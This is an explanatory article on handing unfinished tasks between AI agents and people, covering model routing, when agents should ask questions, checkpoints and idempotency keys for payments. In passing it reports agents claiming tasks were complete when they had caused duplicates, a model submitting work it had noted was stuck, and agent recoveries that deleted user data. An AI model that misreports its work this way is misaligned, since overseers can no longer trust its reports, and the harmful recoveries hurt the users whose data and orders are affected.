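# Handing an unfinished task between AI systems and humans partway through

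## What changes hands when a task is passed on unfinished

A mid-task handoff is the transfer of a task from one worker to another after the work has begun and before it is complete. Either worker can be a person or an AI system. Handoffs between people are as old as shift work, and Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, count them among the most frequent sites of critical error in high-stakes fields. In hospitals, an incomplete report can cause staff to miss a treatment or give it twice. AI adds handoffs between people and machines and between one model and another. When an automated car reaches the limit of what it can handle, the person in the driver's seat has to steer. A language model may work on a program for an hour before a different model, or a person who has not looked at the program all day, has to continue. The plainest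 names for the two parties are sender and receiver, though papers on coding agents mostly use predecessor and successor.

### Assignment, review and approval

An agent is a language model that works through many steps, using tools and receiving their results. Much of the writing about people and agents deals with the start of a task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as "the transfer of task execution authority to a system", and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds the transfer of responsibility and accountability. A handoff can transfer all of these too, but unlike a worker starting a fresh task, whoever takes over may also inherit half-made changes they have to work out and promises somebody else has already made to a customer.

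The term "handoff" is not used consistently. *RobotUse* (2026) uses it for a main agent giving a subagent a new subgoal with its constraints and context, which is an assignment by the definition above. But the subagent also returns to the main agent when it is stuck and the subgoal needs rethinking, and that return is a handoff in the sense used here because the main agent inherits unfinished work.

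A reviewer judges a finished product and may reject it, but does not continue the work. A reviewer who starts fixing the product has become a receiver. Approval of a single step is narrower than review. The agent asks whether it may run one command, the person answers, and the agent carries on. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and treated rules about when an agent must ask for approval as a different design pattern from transfer of control. It listed two mechanisms under transfer of control: interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, and takeover, where the user starts operating the environment directly. Interruption alone does not complete a handoff, because the sender has stopped but no receiver has taken over yet.

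### Control, workspace, knowledge and authority

Suppose an agent handles customer service for a shop. It has cancelled a customer's shipment and sent a refund, which is not yet confirmed, and it is waiting for a manager to approve a replacement. Now a human colleague or another model has to take over the case.

The newcomer gets control, which means the next action is theirs to take. They also get the workspace, which is the files and other objects the sender has changed, in their current state. For the shop, that is the order record, which shows a cancelled shipment. The refund went out through a payment system, so it is a side effect, a change outside the agent's own workspace, and the order record may not show it. Whether the newcomer learns of the refund depends on a separate transfer of knowledge about what the sender did and why. Without that knowledge, they see a cancelled order with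 no record of a refund, and the obvious next step is to send the refund again. Authority, the right to decide, is also separate from control. The authority to approve the replacement belongs to the manager, who may never handle the order, even if the newcomer has control and a complete account of the history.

Control, the workspace and knowledge of the earlier work can be passed on separately, and experimenters rely on this to vary one while holding the others fixed. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have one model start a task and another finish it. The second model always gets control and the workspace, including every file change the first one made. The experimenters either place the earlier conversation directly in the second model's input or save it as a log file, which the model can search with ordinary commands. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) also include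 a condition with no history. The receiver gets the original task, the repository (the program's folder of code) in its state at the moment of interruption, *s*, and a "handoff view", *h*, which they derive from the sender's trajectory, the full sequence of its messages, actions and observed results. They keep *s* fixed and change *h*, so any difference in how the receiver performs comes from the knowledge and not from the files.

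Their data also show that a receiver may learn little about the state of the work from the workspace alone. KC and Budathoki interrupted their first agent at 181 points, and at 61 of them the repository already passed the official tests. In those cases the receiver needed to leave the working repair alone, which is hard to tell from the files if nobody has said that the repair works.

When a person hands off a task, Bishop and colleagues note, the knowledge passed on comes from both system records and the person's own report. The records are precise and timestamped but cover only what someone thought to log, while the report includes intentions and strategy but may omit things the person has forgotten. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) identifies the reason for the task as the item most easily lost. It describes a shared workspace for teams of coding agents, with a handoff command that packages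 that reason with progress, files touched, decisions and open questions.

Unlike the rest of what is handed over, authority does not pass along with the work in a careful system. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a message between agents can carry references and responsibility, but the recipient has to obtain its own authority for the task. For example, an agent that runs engineering calculations cannot inherit the design agent's right to change the design. An earlier decision stays usable only if the objects, conditions and versions it referred to still match.

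However, the limits of authority reach the receiver mostly as text, so they depend on the transfer of knowledge. The test tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) each contain a blocker, an unmet condition such as a missing approval that forbids an action until someone meets it. The source record lists who can resolve the blocker, which actions stay forbidden in the meantime and what the agent may do instead. The agent that then acts has only the handoff text and the rest of its instructions, not the full policy record. In the shop, the manager's missing approval is a blocker, and a note reading "replacement pending" leaves the receiver to guess whether the replacement is waiting for a decision or for delivery.

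A model that takes over a task can correctly describe what the sender has done and then do it again. To test for this, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, built a simulated order service in which the sender changes an address before the receiver takes over. They check the receiver's report of what is complete separately from its record of actions.

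### Three directions, on different clocks

The handover from a car to its driver has the longest research history. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Handoffs matter most at Level 3, where the system performs the whole "dynamic driving task" (DDT), but only under certain conditions, such as dense motorway traffic. The technically equivalent ISO/SAE *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) describes this task as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, including steering, controlling speed and watching the road, but not choosing the destination. The person in the seat is a "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025),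 an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows the SAE text, requires this person to be qualified to drive and receptive both to the system's requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures. Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on such a person. At Level 2, the human is still driving and has to monitor throughout, according to *Levels of Automation* from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) reproduces one of the standard's examples, in which a Level 3 car in a motorway jam comes upon emergency crews diverting traffic to an exit after a crash. The car issues a request to intervene, and the user becomes the driver and steers by hand. The user receives very little besides control. They can see the road, but there is no note about what came before, so a user who was watching a video does not know what the last half-minute of traffic looked like.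 The levels describe the role that the design expects of each party, so the design relies on the user whether or not the user is paying attention.

In the opposite direction, a programmer gives an agent a folder containing a half-written function that exports invoices and one test that still fails, and asks it to finish the work. The agent receives the whole workspace, but most of the knowledge stays in the programmer's head, including the approach that looked good on Monday but turned out to lose cents in rounding. The agent also receives limited authority. For example, it may edit the files in that folder but has to ask before it installs anything.

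Handoffs between models usually have to do with price. In an upward handoff, which papers often call escalation, a cheap model might start repairing a bug, make some edits and fail to get the tests to pass, and then a stronger, more expensive model takes over its files. In a downward handoff, the strong model starts and the cheap one finishes. In both cases, the receiver can have the sender's entire trajectory, word for word, which no human sender could supply.

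The time available for taking over a task differs by several orders of magnitude between driving and desk work. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds for drivers, across 520 cases from the literature. Desk work runs from minutes to days. Li, Jiang and colleagues give their agents two hours for a task, and Tomašev and colleagues allow for delegated processes that last days or weeks. A driver therefore has no time to read a record and depends on what they can see through the windscreen. A person or model at a desk has time to read one, and needs to, because the state of the work depends largely on past events. A programming task also stays the same while the receiver catches up, whereas traffic and a refund moving through a payment system keep changing.

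### How an agent works, and why it runs out of room

Understanding handoffs between models requires some idea of the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software around the model assembles a prompt (the text the model works from) from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as "list the files in this folder". If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool call and control returns to the user.

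Codex sends the earlier conversation along with every request, so at each step the model works from the prompt and whatever it can look up in the workspace. Another model can therefore take over by receiving the next prompt, but it may not get everything the first model had. Some companies do not expose their models' full written reasoning, and in those cases Li, Jiang and colleagues had to leave the reasoning out of the history they passed on. The receiving model got the commands without all of the reasoning behind them. Providers also store the computation for the part of a prompt they have already processed, and a new model brought in mid-conversation cannot reuse it.

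The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text represented by numbers) it can use in one call, input and output together. If each step adds *k* tokens, the history after *N* steps is *kN* tokens long, and the model has read roughly *kN*²/2 tokens in total because it rereads the earlier steps each time. With 1,000 tokens a step, 200 steps leave a history of 200,000 tokens and about 20 million tokens of reading. Stored computation greatly reduces the work of rereading but does not shorten the history. Codex therefore replaces the history with a much shorter stand-in when the token count passes a threshold, a step called compaction. Compaction is a sort of handoff from a model to itself in which control, workspace and authority stay where they were and only the knowledge becomes less detailed.

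Many of the experiments on coding agents take their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent receives a project's code and the text of a bug report or request, and has to edit the files to resolve it. The agent cannot see the tests used to judge its edit. Some of these tests fail on the original code and must pass after the edit. Others already passed and must still pass, to show that the edit broke nothing else. Developers estimated that 196 of the tasks would take under fifteen minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour.

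SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the best models. OpenAI dropped it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), citing growing contamination, which means that the problems have appeared in models' training data. The research group Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The benchmark still works as a format for handoff experiments, where an investigator interrupts one agent partway and compares receivers that start from identical files. Contamination may still skew the comparison slightly. A receiver trained on the solution has less need of the sender's notes, so the notes could look less useful than they would be on unfamiliar code.

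### The order of events

A handoff runs through these steps, although a car gets through them in seconds and skips the writing:

1. A person, a model or a fixed rule decides that the task should move, and to whom.
2. The sender stops, if possible at a point from which another can resume. For the shop's agent the unconfirmed refund makes such a point hard to find.
3. The sender, or the software around it, produces the handoff record, which is whatever text about the earlier work the receiver will get. It may be the full trajectory, a summary or a structured note.
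4. The receiver takes over: it works out where things stand, checks the record against the workspace where it can, and takes its first action.
5. The task may go back. If a person took the shipment case only to chase the manager's approval, the agent can resume once the approval is there.
6. If no receiver responds at step 4, the system needs a fallback, something safe to do with a task that nobody is holding.

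## Deciding when to hand over and to whom

Once work is under way, the current worker can continue, another worker can take over the task as it stands, or another worker can discard what exists and start again from the original request. Restarting can be the better option, though it is easy to overlook because it looks wasteful. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a pair of Claude models in which restarting with the strong model solved more tasks than having it continue the weak model's run, and cost less ($0.90 a task against $1.61).

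### Continue, transfer or restart

Each option has a chance of success, *p*, and a remaining cost, *c*. A transfer adds a cost, *t*, for bringing the receiver up to speed. The sensible choice is the option with the highest expected value, *pV* − *c* − *t*, where *V* is the value of the finished task. Money already spent does not appear in the formula because no option can recover it.

Suppose a cheap model has been working on a bug without much luck. The numbers here are invented:

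| Option | Chance of success | Remaining cost | Transfer cost | Value if a fix is worth $5 | Value if a fix is worth $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model continues | 40% | $0.20 | none | $1.80 | $0.20 |
| Strong model takes over | 70% | $0.90 | $0.30 | $2.30 | −$0.50 |
| Strong model restarts | 80% | $0.75 | none | $3.25 | $0.05 |

The strong model should restart the task if the fix is worth $5, and the cheap model should carry on if it is worth $1. The two options break even at about $1.38. Transferring the unfinished work to the strong model is not the best choice in either case, because the strong model has to read the history and may pick up the cheap model's mistakes. A transfer is better when the earlier work is expensive to repeat. If the cheap model had already finished a data conversion that costs $2 to redo, restarting would be worth only $1.25 for the $5 fix, and transferring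 would be the best choice at $2.30.

Restarting also cannot undo side effects. In the earlier example, the shop's agent has already sent a refund, and starting the case again does not bring the money back. The restarted worker is still taking over a partly finished task, but with less information than a handover would have provided.

### Judging a run from its first few turns

The hard part is *p*. A bug report can look the same whether the cure is one mistyped character or a rewrite of several modules. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, therefore let a cheap model work for a few turns before deciding. A classifier, which they trained on earlier runs with known outcomes, reads those turns and estimates the chance *r*₁ that the cheap model will go on to solve the task. The cheap model continues if

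*r*₁ − λ(*c*₁ − *Kc*) ≥ *r*₂ − λ*c*₂

Here *K* is the number of turns already taken and *c* is the price of one turn. A full run costs *c*₁ with the cheap model and *c*₂ with the strong one, which succeeds with probability *r*₂. The factor λ converts dollars into probability. This is the earlier formula divided by *V*, with λ = 1/*V*. The experiments used a simpler rule with a single threshold, so the cheap model continues whenever *r*₁ is high enough.

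This system has no transfer option. The strong model always restarts from the original description, partly because a strong model that reads a weak one's reasoning can start making the same mistakes. Training a rule for transfers would also have required many expensive runs.

In their data, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 62.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for $22.60 in total, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% for $391.30. Gemini's extra cost was about $9.20 for each additional problem solved, so sending every problem to Gemini makes sense only if a fix is worth more than that.

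Son and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker never does worse with the partial run than with the description alone, since it can ignore what it does not need. However, the theorem leaves out the cost of the exploratory turns, and a trained classifier is not an ideal decision-maker. They scored their router on a scale where 0 means no better than mixing the two models at random and 1 means the strong model's success at the cheap model's price. On 100 held-out SWE-bench problems, reading two turns of DeepSeek's work raised the score from 0.627 to 0.780. On SWE-Smith, a set of problems with artificially inserted bugs, reading GPT-5-mini's turns lowered the score from 0.626 to between 0.48 and 0.55. The classifier had not seen the SWE-Smith test projects in training but had probably seen the SWE-bench ones, so its estimates of *p* may not carry over well to unfamiliar code.

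### Starting strong and handing down

SWE-Router starts with the cheap model. In *AgentBaton*, Li and colleagues compared that order with starting with a strong model. Their strong models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and the cheap one was Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a workstation. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a varied set of command-line jobs, and DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks.

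The researchers first had every model do the tasks alone and recorded its actions. To create a handoff at 45% of a run, they replayed the first 45% of those actions in a container, which reproduced the workspace at that point, and then put the other model in charge. They repeated this at 15, 30, 60, 75 and 90%.

Handing a task from a weaker model to a stronger one was mostly not worthwhile. When Qwen handed over to GPT-5.6 Sol at 30% of its run on DeepSWE, the pair solved 70.8% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for GPT alone, but cost only 6.1% less. With the other two strong models, later handoffs generally saved more money but solved fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, handing over from Qwen to GLM at any of the checkpoints cost more than using GLM alone.

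Downward handoffs did much better at some checkpoints:

| Strong model and benchmark | Hands down to Qwen at | Solved | Strong model alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, DeepSWE | 30% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3, DeepSWE | 45% | 72.57% | 73.45% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSWE | 60% | 67.26% | 68.10% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | 75% | 87.64% | 86.52% | 29.4% |

On DeepSWE, handing over from Kimi to Qwen at 45% solved only one fewer of the 113 tasks than Kimi did alone. Qwen alone solves only 29.2% of these tasks, so most of what it finds difficult seems to be in the part Kimi had already finished. However, these are favourable checkpoints that nobody could have picked in advance. On Terminal-Bench the results varied more, and handing over later did not reliably help.

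The best way to pass on the history also depended on the direction of the handover. When Kimi took over from Qwen 75% of the way through on DeepSWE, it solved 50.4% of tasks at $2.52 a task with the history in a log file, against 37.2% at $5.76 with the whole conversation in its prompt. When the handover went down from Kimi to Qwen, Qwen usually did better with the conversation in its prompt. Taking over 30% of the way through Kimi's run, it solved 69.9% that way and 56.6% with the log. Results were mixed when GPT-5.6 Sol handed over the task. Li and colleagues think this may be because GPT does not expose its full reasoning.

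### Signs that a task is ready

A percentage of the finished run can't be used to time a handover, because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. Li and colleagues therefore looked for cases where Qwen failed from one checkpoint and succeeded from the next, and examined what the strong model had done in between. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had fixed the handling of quoted file paths that contained spaces. In another, Qwen kept fitting curves to a spectrum in the wrong coordinates unless it took over after GPT had worked out the conversion and checked it. In a third, the task was to write a file compressor. GLM's encoder was still wrong 45% of the way through the run, but GLM had traced the fault to the handling of sign bits and the arithmetic coding, which was enough for Qwen to rewrite the encoder and pass.

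From such cases they drew three signs of readiness:

- There is a working artifact, such as a program or prototype that runs or a file that the task requires. A plan or an untried sketch is not enough.
- The artifact has met real feedback, meaning that the agent has run, tested or inspected it and seen the result. A failed test counts if it exposes a specific problem, but a passing test of some unrelated part does not.
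- The remaining work is narrow. It consists of local repair, checking or finishing, and the main approach is settled.

Telling a model about these signs did not work. When Li and colleagues prompted the strong models to hand over when they recognised the signs, Kimi K3 handed over on none of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, GLM-5.3 on 6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on all 113. With GPT's handoffs, the cost per task fell only from $5.32 to $3.75, which suggests that GPT usually handed over late, and the share of tasks solved fell from 68.1% to 62.8%.

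So they trained a separate model to detect when a task is ready to hand over. They collected 4,000 runs by strong models on 2,000 programming tasks and had OpenAI's Codex mark the earliest turn at which all three signs were present. They used these labels to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 2B, to output "ready" or "not ready" after every turn. The training data also included the turns after the marked one, labeled "ready", so that the model can still trigger a handover if it misses the first opportunity. In use, the first "ready" transfers the task permanently. Each verdict typically takes about a third of a second.

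Across 11 pairs of models and both benchmarks, the detector cut costs by 65.9% on average. In 12 of the 22 combinations, the pair solved more than the strong model alone or lost less than 5% in relative terms, while the other 10 lost more. The average somewhat overstates the savings because it counts Qwen, which runs locally, as free. When the receiver was GPT-5.6 Luna, which is cheap but not free, the savings on DeepSWE were still 67 to 74%. Claude Opus 5 handing down to Luna solved 76.1%, compared with 67.3% for Opus alone.

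On Terminal-Bench, the cheap model Luna solved 82.2% of tasks by itself, at $0.07 per task. Three of the five strong models that handed down to Luna did no better, at roughly five to nine times the price. In those three cases, it would have been better to give Luna the whole task from the start.

The detector cannot make that comparison. Codex labelled the runs without seeing whether any receiver succeeded from the marked point, so the detector learned what a ready task looks like but nothing about the receiver. It hands over at the same moment whether the receiver is Qwen or the much stronger Luna. Li and colleagues also got fairly close to the detector's results by handing over at a fixed turn, set to the detector's average. The solve rate was 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points lower than the detector's in four comparisons with Qwen as the receiver.

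### Calling a stronger model for single steps

A handoff can be temporary. In *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026), a small model does the work by default and a large one takes over for individual steps. At each step, the small model proposes five possible actions and a simple checking program scores them. A separate router, rather than the small model itself, then estimates the risk that the task will fail if the small model carries on. The router's inputs include those scores, how uncertain the small model is and how far the task has progressed.

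Suppose a step costs *c*S with the small model and *c*L with the large one, and a failure costs κ. If the small model fails with probability *q*, its expected cost is *c*S + κ*q*, so switching to the large model is cheaper once *q* exceeds (*c*L − *c*S)/κ. With step costs of 1 and 50 and a failure cost of 200, the router should switch when the risk of failure exceeds 24.5%. This calculation assumes that the large model never fails, which is optimistic.

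On TerminalBench, success rose from 81.1% for the small models alone to 93.3%, with the large model taking 33.9% of the steps. A set of hand-written rules reached 95.0% but used the large model for 66.0% of the steps. The test set contained only about 13 tasks, each replayed under several disturbances, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In a text-based household game, a router that relied only on the small model's uncertainty about its next words never handed over to the large model, and success stayed at 64.6%. The full router reached 98.2%. The small model was often wrong when its uncertainty was low, so uncertainty alone was a poor signal for when to hand over.

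Li and colleagues found that a different system, which switched models turn by turn, cost more than a single handoff and was no more accurate. Hemadri and colleagues first trained their small models on the large model's runs, which may make switching between the models smoother. They also report the share of steps rather than the full cost, and the large model has to process the history again each time it is called.

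### Asking a person

A person can step in unasked, but an agent that needs a person's help usually starts by asking a question. This hands over one decision while the agent keeps the task, which takes much less effort than a full takeover. If the agent doesn't ask when it should, the person may have to take over work based on a wrong guess.

Some questions are not worth a person's time at all. The tasks in *JarvisBench* (2026) turn on decisions that belong to the user, such as a preference, an authorization or a judgment about whether a result is acceptable. Facts that the agent could retrieve or compute do not qualify. In practice an agent often cannot tell whether the answer is in its files, and Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out how long it should keep looking. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is there and α the chance that one search finds it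 if it is. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds starts at 30% and falls to 21%, 14% and 8% after one, two and three failures. At some point, it is better to ask a question than to search again.

Agents mostly err by not asking. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or garbled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those about the missing or garbled information. The agents solved 75 to 89% of the tasks when given all the information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

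Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had a recall of 14.0% and a precision of 55.3%, so it mostly guessed without asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59.2% of the gaps, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these tasks, with a recall of 61.2% and a precision of 54.3%. On the programming tasks, no model found more than 37% of the gaps. Claude also sometimes submitted work despite noticing a problem. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed under alignment, it had written in its reasoning that it was stuck.

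The drop in success is partly due to the design, because any unfilled gap makes a task fail and asking a needless question never does. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, found the same weakness in newer models. On information tasks, where users most often leave requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8% and the other models in 5% or less. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Agents were much better at following explicit wishes. On tasks that called for an action, they asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review things first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

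Training can improve how well a model asks about gaps in a task. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question that identified a gap and penalised it for irrelevant questions. The trained model found more gaps and asked fewer irrelevant questions. A model they trained only on database tasks also got better at asking questions on programming tasks.

### Too early, too late

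An agent cannot ask all its questions at the start, because many gaps become visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues showed Claude the description of a database task without the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

Waiting to ask for information can also lower an agent's chance of success. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by withholding a piece of information and supplying it at a fixed point in the run. On short tool-using tasks, the chance of at least one success in three tries was 0.78 if the agent learned what the goal was 10% of the way through, 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%, compared with 0.40 if it never learned the goal. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

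Their abstract goes further and states that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their data do not support this as a general rule. On the programming tasks, learning the goal at 90% of the run still gave 0.71, against 0.46 for never learning it. The groups are small, with around 20 combinations of task and model each, but for code a late answer looks safer than none.

Left to themselves, the models Gulati and colleagues tested asked questions late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which is a little odd because every task had something missing. But its questions do not seem to have helped much, since it completed 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude.

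### What an interruption costs

An agent should ask a question when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong guess, exceeds the cost of interrupting someone. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a report should use calendar quarters rather than fiscal ones. If the wrong table would waste $30 of work and an interruption costs $4, the expected loss from guessing is $6, so the agent should ask. If the mistake would cost only $5 to fix, the agent should guess and mention its assumption. It should lean toward asking before sending payments or messages that can't be taken back.

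Nobody has good data on the right moment to hand over. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) set the threshold in *Magentic-UI*, an experimental interface for working alongside agents, by trying it out, and they name the lack of a ground truth as the main obstacle to doing better. Even rare requests for help can improve results substantially. With a simulated user who had extra information about each task, their agents completed 51.9% of tasks instead of 30.3%, although they asked for help in only 10%. Not all of the gain came from those requests, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

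The same researchers watched 12 people use the system. Six found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. People seem to mind being asked for permission they consider obvious much more than being asked what they want. Unnecessary requests may also make people pay less attention to important ones, much as drivers may come to treat early takeover requests as false alarms.

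How disruptive an interruption is also depends on what else is waiting. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent that still has other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, since the answer may arrive while it works, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. Which question the person should take first depends on the whole queue, so no agent can work out its own question's priority alone. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other had 18 to 31% lower costs on average than three common rules for when to ask.

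The model assumes the person's answers are always right. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other runs.

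## Stopping the work at a point where another can resume

Whoever resumes a stopped task must be able to tell which steps are finished, which have not begun and which are in doubt, using only what the sender left behind. Steps in doubt must be safe to repeat or possible to check. The sender must have stopped working, and whatever it relied on, such as a price or an approval, must still be valid. Most techniques for this are older than language models and come from databases and payment systems, which can crash halfway through a job.

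### Checkpoints and replay

The simplest technique is to save a checkpoint after each completed step. LangChain's LangGraph framework runs an agent as a graph of steps, and LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three settings for when to save. With "sync", LangGraph saves each checkpoint before the next step starts, which is the slowest and safest setting. With "async", it saves while the next step runs, so a crash can lose the latest checkpoint. With "exit", it saves only when the run ends, fails or pauses for a person, so a crash midway loses everything since the last save.

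A paused LangGraph run resumes from the start of the node where it paused, not from the line where it stopped. Suppose one node sends a customer's refund and then asks the manager to approve the replacement. When the manager answers, the node runs again from the top and sends the refund again. LangChain's *Interrupts* therefore advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in several frameworks. An action before the pause ran twice in the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, but only once in three other frameworks, which save and reuse the results of completed work.

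Temporal, a workflow engine (software that runs long multi-step jobs), uses a log to resume interrupted work. The code asks the Temporal service to arrange each action, and the service records each event. If the worker running the code crashes, Temporal waits ten seconds by default and reschedules the work. A worker then reruns the code from the original input, using any results already in the log instead of repeating those actions. This works only if the code takes the same path each time. A model given the same prompt twice may return different actions, so the log must also contain the model's answers.

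### The unconfirmed refund

Neither technique covers an action that took effect just before the crash. Suppose the shop's software handles a $60 refund like this:

1. It writes "refund started" to its log.
2. It sends the request to the payment provider.
3. The provider pays.
4. The provider sends back a confirmation.
5. The software writes "refund complete" to the log.

If the process stops between steps 3 and 5, the log contains only "refund started", just as it would if the process had stopped before step 2, when no money had moved. Repeating the refund on restart because the log doesn't list it as complete would give the customer $120 if the first refund had gone through, but skipping it would leave the customer with nothing if it hadn't. Temporal's *Activity Definition* warns of duplicate charges from this kind of crash, and Temporal's *Life Without Idempotency* says that Temporal guarantees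 only that an action runs "at least once".

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label for one intended operation, such as "refund-order-1182". The software saves the key at step 1 and sends it with the request. If a provider that supports keys receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result and does not pay again. The receiver can then resend the request without knowing whether the first one went through. If it did, they get its confirmation, and if it didn't, the provider pays the customer the $60 now. The payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if details such as the amount have changed, as Li notes in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026).

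Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software at this point. The software carried out recorded model responses on a test system for alerts, tickets and cases. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, each of three simple versions repeated the action 117 times, and the full version, with keys, never did. Another version, which had keys but did not consult the test system after a crash, also repeated nothing, but in all 100 crash trials it could not tell whether the action had taken effect. A key makes it safe to resend the refund, but somebody still has to resend it or look it up before the shop knows whether it went through.

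The full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest. Xu's trials also reuse only 24 cases, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how often agents fail in practice.

### Requests still on their way

Many services do not accept keys. With those services, the receiver can check the provider's list of refunds and resend the request only if the refund is missing. This works if the provider has either processed the first request or never received it, but it can fail if the request is still on its way.

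Li proves that no amount of checking solves this. Suppose a request has had no answer by time *t*₀. It may be lost, or it may take effect later, at *t*₀ + δ. New entries appear in the provider's list after a lag λ. To finish the task if the request was lost, a worker has to resend it by some time *t*₀ + *T*. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, the two cases look identical until then, so the worker also resends when the request was only delayed, and the customer gets two refunds. If the provider guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the worker can wait Δ + λ and then check, but few providers publish such a limit.

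Li also ran agents through 25,930 episodes with six simulated services. Originally, only billing and one social platform accepted keys. In a second version, every action that could create a duplicate accepted them. Duplicates fell sharply across four models:

| What happened to the request | Duplicates with few keys | Duplicates with keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
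| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25% | 0% |
| It took effect after the agent had stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Strong models have learned to check before they retry. In a separate comparison, six of them produced duplicates in 0.5% of episodes when the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was late. Waiting helped when delays were short and predictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right number of actions in 84% of episodes and took 50 simulated minutes on average. Using keys gave the right number in 92% of episodes and took less than a minute.

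Agents produced fewer duplicates when they had no way to check (13%) than when they could (about 30%). Without a list to consult, they usually asked a simulated operator, who knew the answer. A receiver who finds no trace of the refund should therefore be slow to conclude that nobody sent it. The sender's report may not help much either, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

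### Who makes the key

A key prevents duplicates only if the receiver sends the same one again. Li found no duplicates among 432 late requests that agents sent again with the original key. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced a duplicate.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports the same problem in a small pilot. A model that had to label its own operations gave the same operation a new label after a failure, and harm did not detectably fall. The paper also covers failures that were not deliberately injected. Agents were writing code to operate simulated apps, mostly a shop, and some of the code crashed partway. In 143 cases, the database confirmed that some changes had already taken effect. Recovery was harmful in 30 of these, or about a quarter when weighted to the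 whole collection. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted the user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. A key does little to prevent mistakes that don't repeat an earlier operation.

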